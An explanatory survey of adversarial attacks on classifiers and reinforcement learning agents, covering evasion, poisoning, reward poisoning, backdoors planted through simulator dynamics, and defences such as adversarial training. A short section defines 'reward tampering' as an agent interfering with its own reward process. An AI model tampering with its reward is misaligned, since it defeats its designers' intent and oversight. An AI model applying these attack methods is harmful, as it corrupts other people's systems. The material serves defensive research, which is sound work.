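# Training-time and test-time attacks on classifiers and their counterparts in reinforcement learning

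## Classifiers, reinforcement learning agents and what an attacker can change

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit how computer systems learn from data, and of defences against them. Its oldest targets are classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories such as spam and legitimate mail. Reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error to make sequences of decisions, became targets later. *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Pintor and colleagues, 2021) describes the attacks on them as strongly inspired by the older attacks on classifiers. An attacker can corrupt what either kind of system learns from, or the inputs it receives after it has learned. If the two families of attack match closely, much of what researchers know about protecting classifiers should also apply to agents.

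### Classifiers

A two-class classifier computes a score $f_\theta(x)$ for an input $x$, for example the pixel values of an image, and returns one label if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. The parameters $\theta$ are numbers that training has to set. In supervised learning the training data are pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ of an input and its correct label. A loss function $\ell$ measures how badly the score for $x_i$ disagrees with $y_i$, and training looks for the parameters with the smallest average loss:

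$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big).$$

For neural networks the usual method is gradient descent: compute how the loss changes with each parameter, shift every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat. (An attacker can compute the same kind of gradient with respect to the input, which is the idea behind the fast gradient sign method.)

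The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the score is zero, and the label switches there. The margin of an input is its distance from that boundary. For example, a classifier with two input features might have the fitted score $3x_1 + 4x_2 - 5$. The input $(2, 1)$ scores 5, so it gets the positive label. The boundary is the line $3x_1 + 4x_2 = 5$, and the margin is $5/\sqrt{3^2+4^2} = 1$. No change shorter than 1 can alter the label, but a slightly longer change does if it goes straight towards the line, which it crosses at $(1.4, 0.2)$.

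How large a change the attacker needs depends on how one measures change. For images, the limit commonly applies to each pixel separately. If the attacker may shift each of the two features by up to $\varepsilon$, any $\varepsilon$ above $5/(3+4) \approx 0.71$ is enough.

The attacker can also cause the same error by leaving the input at $(2, 1)$ and corrupting the training data until the fitted constant is $-11$ instead of $-5$. The input then scores $-1$ and gets the wrong label. This is called poisoning, a training-time attack, whereas changing the input is evasion, a test-time attack. Poisoning is harder to plan because the attacker has to predict how the corrupted data will change the result of the minimisation above, which puts one optimisation problem inside another.

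### Agents and Markov decision processes

The usual mathematical model of an agent's task is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$ for the next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $R(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and action.

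*Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses an example in which an agent moves along a row of states with a goal, and the best plan is always to move right. The version here has three ordinary states, A, B and C, with the goal G to the right of C. The agent starts in A and can move left or right, but moving left from A leaves it in A. As in the paper, the move into G has a reward of 1 and every other move has a reward of $-0.1$. The episode ends when the agent reaches G. The discount factor is $\gamma = 0.9$.

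A policy is a rule for choosing an action from what the agent observes, and the agent's aim is a policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards, $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$ The action value $Q(s,a)$ is what the agent can expect in total if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts optimally from then on. Action values obey a recursive equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

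$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

One can solve the example by working back from the goal. Going right from C is worth 1. Going right from B gives a reward of $-0.1$ and leads to C, so it is worth $-0.1 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.8$. Going right from A is worth $-0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.62$. The other values follow in the same way.

| State | Value of going left | Value of going right |
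|---|---|---|
| A | 0.458 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.458 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.62 | 1 |

The gap between the columns is how much an agent loses by making one wrong move and then playing perfectly. In C, it is 0.38. The gap is somewhat like a classifier's margin, because a learner still picks the right action if its estimates are off by less than half the gap.

Realistic problems have too many states for a table, so a neural network estimates the action values or produces the policy directly. The agent also rarely observes the state directly. A car's software, for example, receives camera images and other sensor readings. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the partially observable MDP, in which the agent receives an observation that depends on the state, as the more general model for research on attacks. This distinction matters for security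 because an attacker can falsify the observation without changing the state.

### How an agent gets its training data

In the standard supervised setting, a classifier's training set exists before training begins. If an attacker flips one label, the other examples are unchanged and still move the parameters in the right direction. A reinforcement learning agent instead collects its data by acting, so what it has learned so far determines what data it collects next.

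The chain shows how much difference this can make. Suppose the agent keeps an estimate of every action value, all starting at 0, and always takes the move with the higher estimate. After each move, it replaces the estimate for that move with the reward it received plus 0.9 times the best estimate in the state it reached. (This is Q-learning, a standard algorithm, with the largest possible step size.) On its first move from A, the agent happens to try right, and an attacker subtracts 1 from the reward. The estimate for going right becomes $-1.1$. The next time the agent is in A, it goes left, which leaves it in A with a reward of $-0.1$. As it keeps going left, the estimate for that move falls towards $-0.1/(1-0.9) = -1$ but never reaches $-1.1$. One false reward therefore keeps the agent in A for good, and it never collects the data that would correct the estimate for going right. Without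 the attack, that estimate would have been $-0.1$, going left would have looked worse after two tries at most, and the agent would have gone right again.

This learner is unusually fragile because it never explores. An agent that sometimes moves at random would eventually leave A again, and would correct the estimate if the attacker had stopped by then. *Disturbing Reinforcement Learning Agents with Corrupted Rewards* (2021) studies how the probability of a corrupted reward and the agent's exploration strategy together affect whether learning converges.

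### Threat models

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do. The closest thing to a standard vocabulary comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its taxonomy first separates the training stage, where poisoning happens, from the deployment stage, where evasion happens. It then sorts attackers' objectives by the kind of damage. An availability breakdown makes a system useless to the people who rely on it. An integrity violation makes it produce the outputs the attacker wants. A privacy compromise leaks information about the model or its training data, and has little bearing on the comparison between classifiers and agents.

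Among integrity attacks, Vassilev and colleagues call an evasion attack untargeted if the attacker accepts any wrong label and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one. For poisoning, "targeted" instead means that the attack changes the model's predictions on a small number of chosen inputs and leaves its other predictions unchanged.

*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) expresses the goal of an attack on an agent as a reward function for the attacker, $g(s,a,r)$. If $g = -r$, the attacker tries to do as much damage as possible. If $g$ is 1 when the agent's action matches a target policy and 0 otherwise, the attacker tries to make the agent follow that policy. Demontis and colleagues add the goal of steering the environment into a chosen state, such as a car leaving a curve and hitting the guardrail.

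A white-box attacker, in the NIST sense, knows the whole system, including its training data and architecture. This assumption is often unrealistic, but defenders need a worst case to test against. A black-box attacker knows next to nothing about how the model works and can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. A gray-box attacker's knowledge falls anywhere between the two.

The taxonomy lists six attacker capabilities: control of training data, control of the model's parameters, control of test data, control of source code, the ability to query the model, and "label limit". The last is really a restriction, because it means the attacker cannot choose the labels of the training examples. An attacker who plants a backdoor, a behaviour that a chosen trigger later sets off, typically needs to control both training and test data.

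The budget limits how much the attacker may change. For a classifier, it might be $\varepsilon$ per pixel or a share of the training set. For an agent, it might be the total size of all changes to the rewards, or the number of steps with a false reward. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence* (2019) considers an attacker who alters the reward at about 5% of steps. McMahan and colleagues use a more flexible limit, a set of permitted manipulations that can depend on what has just happened. For example, the set might include only false camera images that look like the true one.

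A claim that a learner is vulnerable means little unless it specifies the attacker's budget, because an attacker with no limits can make almost any learner fail. How much a bounded attacker can do also depends on the task. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) derives necessary and sufficient conditions for an attacker with a bounded budget to impose a target policy in linear MDPs, where rewards and transitions are linear in known features. Some tasks turn out to resist low-budget attacks even when the learner uses an ordinary algorithm with no defence.

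### The signals in the agent's loop

A trained classifier has one input to attack, but an agent exchanges several signals with its environment at every step. McMahan and colleagues list them in order: the environment enters a state, the agent receives an observation, the environment receives the agent's action, and the agent receives a reward. An attacker can intervene at each of these points. Changing the state, which they call a state attack, replaces the state that the last action led to, so it is equivalent to changing the transition. The table shows the effect of applying each attack once to the chain, with losses in discounted reward counted from the step of the attack.

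| Signal | What the attacker does | What it affects directly | One attack on a trained agent in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Gives the agent a false view of the state | The agent's action | The agent sees B; it still goes right and loses nothing |
| Action | Swaps the action on its way to the environment | The reward and the next state | Right becomes left; the agent loses 0.38 |
| Transition | Changes where the action leads | The next state and all that follows | Right leads to A, with a reward of −0.1; the agent loses 0.542 |
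| Reward | Reports a false number to the agent | Only what the agent learns | The agent reaches G as before |

Observation tampering is harmless in the first row because the best policy in this example goes right everywhere, so confusing one state with another doesn't change the agent's action. To do harm, the attacker needs two situations in which the policy acts differently and a budget large enough to make one look like the other. Similarly, an evasion attack needs an input close enough to a decision boundary for the attacker to push it across.

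The last row is more general. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) explains that researchers usually class reward poisoning as a training-time attack because a false reward has no effect on behaviour once learning has stopped. While the agent is still learning, all four signals are training data. *New Challenges in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that an attack on any one of them can then spread to the others, since states shape actions, actions shape rewards and next states, and all of them are used to update the policy.

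Wu and colleagues find that most attacks target the state and the agent's perception of it, while relatively few target rewards or actions. Attacks on transitions often use a second, hostile agent that applies forces to a simulated robot or changes physical parameters. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats these as a separate family from observation attacks. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the attacker is the developer of a simulator in which other people train their agents. The attacker plants a backdoor by altering only the simulator's dynamics, without changing or even seeing a reward. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues report that such backdoors carried over to real robots.

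The attacker's planning problem is also different in reinforcement learning, because there are several signals to falsify over many steps. McMahan and colleagues prove that the best attack against an agent with a fixed policy solves another MDP, in which the attacker's actions are the permitted falsifications. The attacker gets four turns for every step of the original task, so its discount factor is $\gamma^{1/4}$, about 0.974 in the example. An attacker who can watch and interfere with the interaction can therefore train an attack with ordinary reinforcement learning, without knowing the environment or the agent's policy beforehand. The attacker may hold back now to do more damage later, which an attacker with a single image to misclassify has no reason to do.

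### The comparison to be tested

In the proposed comparison, tampering with a trained agent's observations resembles evasion because the attacker perturbs the input and makes the output wrong without changing the parameters. Reward poisoning resembles data poisoning because the attacker corrupts what the learner learns from, and the resulting model is wrong even on clean inputs. *Adversarial Sequential Decision Making*, a 2022 tutorial by Radanović, Singla and colleagues, makes nearly the same distinction. Its example of a test-time attack is false observations that lower a trained agent's performance, and its example of a training-time attack is false rewards and transitions that force a target policy on a learner. Vassilev and colleagues also hold that data poisoning applies to every learning paradigm, including reinforcement learning.

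All this supports using the comparison to sort attacks, but results for classifiers may not carry over to agents. Demontis and colleagues warn that the peculiarities of reinforcement learning make classifier attacks less straightforward to apply to agents, and that researchers had tried only some of them. One difficulty, according to Wu and colleagues, is that the harm from a perturbation may take many steps to appear, which complicates both the attack and any measurement of its success.

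The second half of the comparison, between labels and rewards, looks weaker than the first. A label gives the correct answer for an input, whereas a reward only scores the action the agent tried, and learning carries its effect back to the action values of earlier states. It is not quite clear where a falsified reward belongs among the NIST capabilities, which refer to training samples and label limits.

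### Two meanings of "reward tampering"

The phrase "reward tampering" invites confusion, because two research communities use it for different culprits. In security papers the tampering is mostly the work of an outsider. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence*, for example, "tampering" with a few rewards, picked to maximise the defending agent's loss, is one of four attacks by an outsider that the authors investigated. (They found another more effective and used that one instead: it manipulates the states so that the agent becomes less likely to take the best action.)

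In AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue what their designers intend, "reward tampering" refers to tampering by the agent itself. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) defines it as the agent interfering with the process that computes its reward, such as the code or the human feedback behind it. The paper distinguishes this from reward gaming, where the agent exploits a badly specified reward function but leaves the process intact. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) uses the term in the same sense, for an agent with an incentive to alter its own reward function.

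What a defence has to achieve depends on whether an outsider or the agent itself tampers with the reward. When an outsider does it, a learner that discounts suspicious rewards serves both the agent's goals and its designers'. An agent that tampers with its own reward has no reason to use such a filter, because it is trying to obtain the false reward. "Reward poisoning" is the safer term for an outsider's tampering with rewards while an agent is still learning.

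## Test-time attacks: changing the input to a trained classifier

In a test-time attack the parameters $\theta$ stay fixed, so the attacker searches only over perturbations $\delta$ of the input:

$$\max_{\delta \in S}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big).$$

The set $S$ of permitted perturbations defines the budget. The usual budget lets each coordinate change by at most $\varepsilon$, written $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$. Other budgets limit the Euclidean length $\|\delta\|_2$ or the sum of the absolute changes $\|\delta\|_1$. If the classifier labels $x$ correctly and $x+\delta$ wrongly, then $x+\delta$ is an adversarial example.

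### The linear case

For a classifier with the score $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$, one can solve the attacker's problem exactly. A perturbation changes the score by $\sum_i w_i \delta_i$. Suppose the score is positive and the attacker wants to lower it. The best move is to shift every coordinate by the full $\varepsilon$ against the sign of its weight, $\delta_i = -\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$, which lowers the score by $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. (For a negative score the signs reverse.) The smallest per-coordinate change that reaches the decision boundary is therefore

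$$\varepsilon^* = \frac{|f(x)|}{\sum_i |w_i|}.$$

Now suppose a classifier has 10,000 input features, each with a weight of $0.01$ or $-0.01$, and gives an input a score of 1. The absolute weights add up to 100, so $\varepsilon^* = 1/100 = 0.01$. Changing a feature by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the score lowers it by only 0.0001, but doing this to all 10,000 features lowers it by 1, which brings it to the boundary. Any larger change in the same directions flips the label.

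Random noise of the same size barely changes the score. If a coin toss decides the direction of each change, the contributions mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by about $0.0001 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.01$, a hundredth of what the attacker achieves. A classifier can therefore be accurate on noisy inputs and still fail on a deliberate perturbation no larger than the noise.

The value of $\varepsilon^*$ depends strongly on the number of inputs. With $n$ inputs and weights of $\pm 1/\sqrt{n}$, an input with a score of 1 is always at a Euclidean distance of 1 from the boundary, but $\varepsilon^*$ is $1/\sqrt{n}$. That is 0.5 for four inputs and about 0.0026 for the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, which is less than the smallest brightness step an 8-bit image can record (1/255, or about 0.0039).

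### From malware to images

Test-time attacks are older than the interest in deep learning. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) note that earlier work had already studied evasion of linear and some other simple classifiers. They extended it to any classifier whose score has a gradient. Their attacker lowers the score by gradient descent on the input and moves the input back to the edge of the permitted region whenever it gets too far from the original.

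Their main test was on a detector of malicious PDF files that counts how often certain keywords occur in a file. Adding a keyword is easy but removing one can break the file, so the attacker could only increase the counts, up to a limit on the total number of additions. When a linear detector mistakenly flagged 0.5% of legitimate files, 5 to 10 additions were almost always enough to evade it. When the total change is limited, the best attack on a linear score puts all of the change into the input with the largest weight. The attack therefore kept adding the same keyword until its count reached the cap, then went on to the next.

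Neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade. Biggio and colleagues attributed this to regions where the classifier's score is nearly flat, so that gradient descent stops after a few steps. The attack worked far more often when they added a term to its objective that moved the malicious file closer to known legitimate ones. A failed gradient attack is therefore weak evidence that a classifier is secure.

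Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same weakness in deep networks for images and coined the term "adversarial examples". They looked for the smallest perturbation, in Euclidean length, that gives an image a chosen wrong label while keeping all pixel values valid. Solving this exactly is impractical for a neural network, so they minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the loss for the wrong label. They always succeeded, and the changes were barely visible. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, average distortions of about 0.06 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 reduced accuracy to zero. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits almost unreadable, yet a network still classified 51% of them correctly.

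### The fast gradient sign method

This search was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step that treats the network as if it were linear near the image:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(f_\theta(x), y)\big).$$

The attacker computes the loss for the correct label and then its gradient with respect to each pixel, by the same backward pass that training uses for the parameters. The attacker keeps only the sign of each component and changes each pixel by $\varepsilon$ in that direction. For a linear classifier this gives exactly the optimal attack derived above. (The method carries over to agents that play video games, with the game screen as the input.)

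With $\varepsilon = 0.25$ on MNIST, a linear classifier got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong. A neural network got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its mistakes. A quarter of the brightness range is a large and visible change, but MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and people can still read the digits easily.

### Projected gradient descent

One large step can fail to change the label, because the gradient changes along the way. Suppose the score is $4(\delta - 0.5)^2 - 0.5$, where $\delta$ is the perturbation of a single input, and the budget is $\varepsilon = 1$. At $\delta = 0$ the score is 0.5, and it falls at first as $\delta$ increases. The fast gradient sign method jumps to $\delta = 1$, where the score is 0.5 again, so the label stays the same. An attacker who takes steps of 0.25 and recomputes the gradient each time reaches a score of $-0.25$ after one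 step, which changes the label, and $-0.5$ after two.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is this second approach. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test of robustness. The attacker starts from a random point within the budget and repeats the update

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(f_\theta(x^t), y)\big)\Big),$$

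where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$, the projection, returns the nearest permitted point. For a per-pixel budget, the projection simply cuts each pixel back to the range from $x_i - \varepsilon$ to $x_i + \varepsilon$ and to valid brightness values.

PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation, because the loss has many local maxima. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at different perturbations, but their final losses were nearly the same. They conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients would do much better. They acknowledged that rare perturbations with much higher loss might still exist.

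The form of the perturbation budget matters as well as its size. A limit on the total change allows the attacker to alter a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) adds a cap on each coordinate to such a limit. On an ordinary ImageNet network, a cap of 4/255 lowered one attack's success rate only from 89% to 85%, because the attack spread its changes more widely. It can do so only if the projection enforces the cap at every step. Clipping the finished perturbation instead lowered the success rate by up to 88 percentage points.

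### Why attacks transfer between models

The gradient methods above assume a white-box attacker. A black-box attacker can't compute the target's gradient but can often attack a substitute model instead, because an adversarial example for one model frequently fools another. Biggio and colleagues simulated an attacker who collects 100 PDF files, has the target classify them, trains a substitute on those labels and attacks it. Without the extra term, the resulting files evaded the target only slightly less often than files made with full knowledge of the target.

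The linear case shows why an attack can transfer between models that match only roughly, provided the attacker can make larger changes to the input. Suppose the substitute's weights have the same sign as the target's for a share $p$ of the 10,000 inputs in the earlier example. An attack computed on the substitute pushes the target's score in the intended direction on those inputs and in the opposite direction on the rest, so the required change per input rises from 0.01 to $0.01/(2p-1)$. That is 0.02 if 75% of the signs agree and 0.05 if 60% agree. At 50%, the pushes cancel and the attack fails.

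Szegedy and colleagues trained networks on two separate halves of MNIST to test how well adversarial examples transfer when the perturbation is larger than the minimum needed to fool the first network. Minimal adversarial examples for a network trained on one half caused an error rate of only 5.9% on a network trained on the other, compared with 2.4% for random noise of the same size. When they enlarged the perturbations from about 0.06 to 0.1, the error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise of that size.

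Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that attacks transfer between models because the models learn similar weights from similar data. They made adversarial examples for a neural network and gave them to a linear classifier and to a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds strongly only near particular points. When the linear classifier and the original network both misclassified an example, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. For the RBF network, the figure was 54.3%. Linear behaviour in the original network therefore seems to account for much, but not all, of the transfer.

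### Why such inputs exist

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise because networks that are easy to train behave almost linearly, and in high dimension a linear score is enough to produce such examples. Szegedy and colleagues had suggested that adversarial examples might instead be rare pockets scattered finely among ordinary inputs, as the rational numbers are among the reals. But when Goodfellow and colleagues followed the gradient-sign direction away from an image, they found wide, unbroken stretches of wrong labels. The success of a one-step attack that assumes linearity also supports their account. So does the result for an RBF network, which is far from linear. It misclassified 55.4% of adversarial digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%.

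*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tests the assumption that a network is linear around an image. Many networks are piecewise linear, so one can compute exactly where the pieces begin and end on the line from an image to its adversarial version. The line crossed many pieces, and more of them in the gradient-sign direction than in random directions. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation. The result does rule out exact linearity around the image, but the network could still be approximately linear, because a function made of many short pieces can be close to a straight line overall. However, Mądry and colleagues found that successful perturbations were less and less related to the gradient at the original image as the budget grew, which is hard to explain even with approximate linearity.

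The other main explanation is that images may contain patterns that predict the label well but that a small perturbation can reverse, and a classifier trained only for accuracy learns to use them. For example, suppose each of 10,000 inputs equals $0.02y$ plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, where the label $y$ is $1$ or $-1$. Each input alone is a weak predictor of the label, but the average of all the inputs has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign is correct 97.7% of the time. If an attacker shifts each input by 0.04 against the label, a small change compared with the noise, the sign is correct only 2.3% of the time.

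Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues tested this idea in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They perturbed training images so that a network assigned each one to a different, chosen class, relabelled each image with that class, and trained a new network on the results. Most of the labels looked wrong to a person, yet the new network classified many ordinary test images correctly. It could only have learned this from the perturbations, so they must have contained patterns that also predict the class in ordinary images.

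The two explanations are compatible. High dimension explains how many slight changes to an input add up to a large change in the classifier's output, and fragile features explain why a well-trained classifier relies on patterns that slight changes can reverse. Fragile features also explain why attacks transfer between networks trained on separate data, since both datasets contain the same patterns. This explanation implies that a classifier that ignores fragile patterns loses some accuracy on clean inputs.

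### Adversarial training

The most widely studied defence is to train on adversarial examples. Mądry and colleagues express it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big].$$

The inner maximisation is the attack. The outer minimisation is ordinary training, except that the loss comes from the worst permitted version of each input. In practice, one takes a batch of training images, runs PGD on each against the current parameters, updates the parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed images, and repeats with fresh perturbations for the next batch. (Some defences against poisoned training data also use adversarial training.)

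For a linear classifier the inner problem has the solution derived earlier. With labels $y = \pm 1$ and the logistic loss, the loss under attack is

$$\log\Big(1 + \exp\big(\varepsilon \textstyle\sum_i |w_i| - y f(x)\big)\Big).$$

Training therefore treats each score as if it were worse by $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. In the example with 10,000 inputs, an attack with a budget of 0.01 reduces a score of 1 to 0, so training has to increase the score relative to the sum of the absolute weights.

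The worst perturbation of an image changes with the neural network's parameters, so improving the parameters on one set of perturbed images might not improve the worst case. Danskin's theorem shows that it does if the loss is smooth and the attack finds a true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for these networks, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

Mądry and colleagues trained a wide network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, with a budget of 8/255 per pixel. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture after ordinary training. Under attack, its accuracy depended on the attacker:

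| Attack on the adversarially trained network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| PGD computed on an ordinarily trained copy | 86.0% |
| PGD computed on an adversarially trained copy | 64.2% |
| Fast gradient sign method, white-box | 56.1% |
| PGD with 7 steps, white-box | 50.0% |
| PGD with 20 steps, white-box | 45.8% |

Testing with only the fast gradient sign method would have overestimated the network's robustness by at least ten percentage points. Transfer attacks were much weaker here, especially those built on an ordinarily trained copy of the network. Network size also mattered. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks gave every image the same label.

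Training against PGD takes several times as much computation as ordinary training, so many researchers would prefer to use a one-step attack. At large perturbation budgets, however, Mądry and colleagues found that a network trained this way learned to handle the one-step perturbations but had no resistance to PGD. This sudden failure is now called catastrophic overfitting, and it remains a problem. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) adds a safeguard to a fast method that fails in about half of its runs. With the safeguard, none of four runs failed, and a small network reached 50.45% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

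### Certified radii and randomised smoothing

Accuracy under attack is an upper limit on true robustness, because a better attack may lower it. A certificate proves that no perturbation within the budget changes the label. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) defines certified accuracy as the share of test inputs for which a verifier finds such a proof. Certified accuracy is a lower limit on true robustness, so it can never exceed accuracy under attack.

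Szegedy and colleagues had already suggested an approach to such proofs in 2013. For each layer of an image network, they calculated an upper bound on how much it can magnify a change in its input. If the product of these bounds is small, adversarial examples can't exist. But the product for the eight layers of their network is roughly 790,000, even without the normalisation layers, so the guarantee is useless in practice.

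Randomised smoothing gets a usable guarantee by changing the classifier. One adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and returns the most frequent label. Let $p$ be the probability that a noisy copy gets this label. If $p$ is above one half, the smoothed classifier's label can't change for any perturbation of Euclidean length less than

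$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of the normal distribution. The proof asks how fast $p$ could fall if the attacker moved the centre of the noise by $\delta$. Among all regions of input space with probability $p$, the one that loses most is a half-space whose edge is perpendicular to $\delta$. Its probability falls to $\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \|\delta\|_2/\sigma\big)$, which stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2 < R$.

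For the linear classifier with score $3x_1 + 4x_2 - 5$, the input $(2,1)$ lies at a distance of 1 from the boundary. With $\sigma = 1$, a noisy copy stays on the correct side with probability $\Phi(1) \approx 0.84$, and the formula gives a radius of exactly 1, equal to that distance.

For a neural network, one has to estimate $p$ by sampling and use a cautious lower bound, so the certificate holds only with high probability. If $\sigma = 0.5$ and the lower bound is 0.9, the radius is $0.5 \times 1.28 = 0.64$. More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to classify, and each prediction requires many passes through the network. The guarantee is also weak against per-pixel budgets. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a change of $\varepsilon$ in each has a Euclidean length of about $55\varepsilon$. A certified radius of 0.5 therefore covers a per-pixel change of only about 2.3/255.

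### Current robustness and its cost

The public leaderboard RobustBench measures accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 robust models on RobustBench with ordinarily trained ones. The first two columns of figures below describe the most robust model in each category. The last column gives the average loss of clean accuracy across all models in the category, compared with ordinary training of the same or a similar architecture.

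| Dataset and budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Average loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 93.6% | 75.28% | 7.59 points |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean length 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 3.50 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel | 75.13% | 44.78% | 17.47 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | 78.80% | 62.12% | 8.52 points |

CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes, compared with ten in CIFAR-10, and ImageNet has larger, more varied photographs. The ImageNet figures use half the per-pixel budget of the main CIFAR-10 test, so the results aren't directly comparable. Bunzel's comparison dates from July 2026, but the newest models on the leaderboard are from 2024.

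The most robust models have clean accuracy 5.9 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 12.2 points lower on ImageNet than the best ordinary classifiers of any architecture, which reach 99.5% and 91.0%. Part of that difference comes from the architecture rather than from adversarial training. The table gives a fairer comparison by matching architectures, though for about half of the models Bunzel used a related architecture because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. On ImageNet every match was exact, and the average loss was still 8.52 points.

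On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best robust accuracy is about 30 points higher than Mądry and colleagues' 45.8%, even though it was measured with a stronger test. Small networks have improved much less. *Robust Alignment* (2026), for example, lists an established training method that gives a small network 81.11% clean accuracy and 50.09% under AutoAttack. Larger networks and, in some cases, extra training data therefore probably explain much of the improvement in the best results.

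All these figures also fall quickly as the perturbation budget grows. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that one small network with PGD training on CIFAR-10 has an AutoAttack accuracy of 46.95% at 8/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255, where random guessing would get 10%.

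## Training-time attacks: moving a classifier's decision boundary

A poisoning attacker corrupts the classifier's training data and leaves the test input unchanged, which suits an attacker who has no access to that input. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang et al., 2018) gives the example of a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's emails. The retailer can't edit those emails, but it can get its own text into the filter's training data by emailing people at the organisation that trains the filter. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) points out that any classifier is exposed to this kind of attack if its operators retrain it on data they collect while it is in use.

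### A two-level problem

Let $D_c$ be the clean training data and $D_p$ the examples that the attacker adds. The attacker's problem is

$$\max_{D_p}\ L_{\text{val}}\big(\hat\theta\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta\ L_{\text{train}}\big(\theta;\ D_c \cup D_p\big).$$

The inner minimisation is ordinary training, and the outer maximisation is the attacker's choice of data. The attacker computes the trained classifier's loss, $L_{\text{val}}$, on clean examples collected to stand in for future test inputs. The budget limits how many examples $D_p$ may contain and often what they may look like. The problem has the same structure if the attacker alters existing examples instead of adding new ones.

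In evasion, one backward pass gives the attacker the gradient. A poisoned example affects the loss on clean inputs only through the parameters that training produces, so its gradient is harder to compute. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, give the resulting gradient with respect to a poisoned input $x_p$:

$$\nabla_{x_p} L_{\text{val}} = -\big(\nabla_{x_p}\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}\big)\,\big(\nabla^2_\theta L_{\text{train}}\big)^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{val}}.$$

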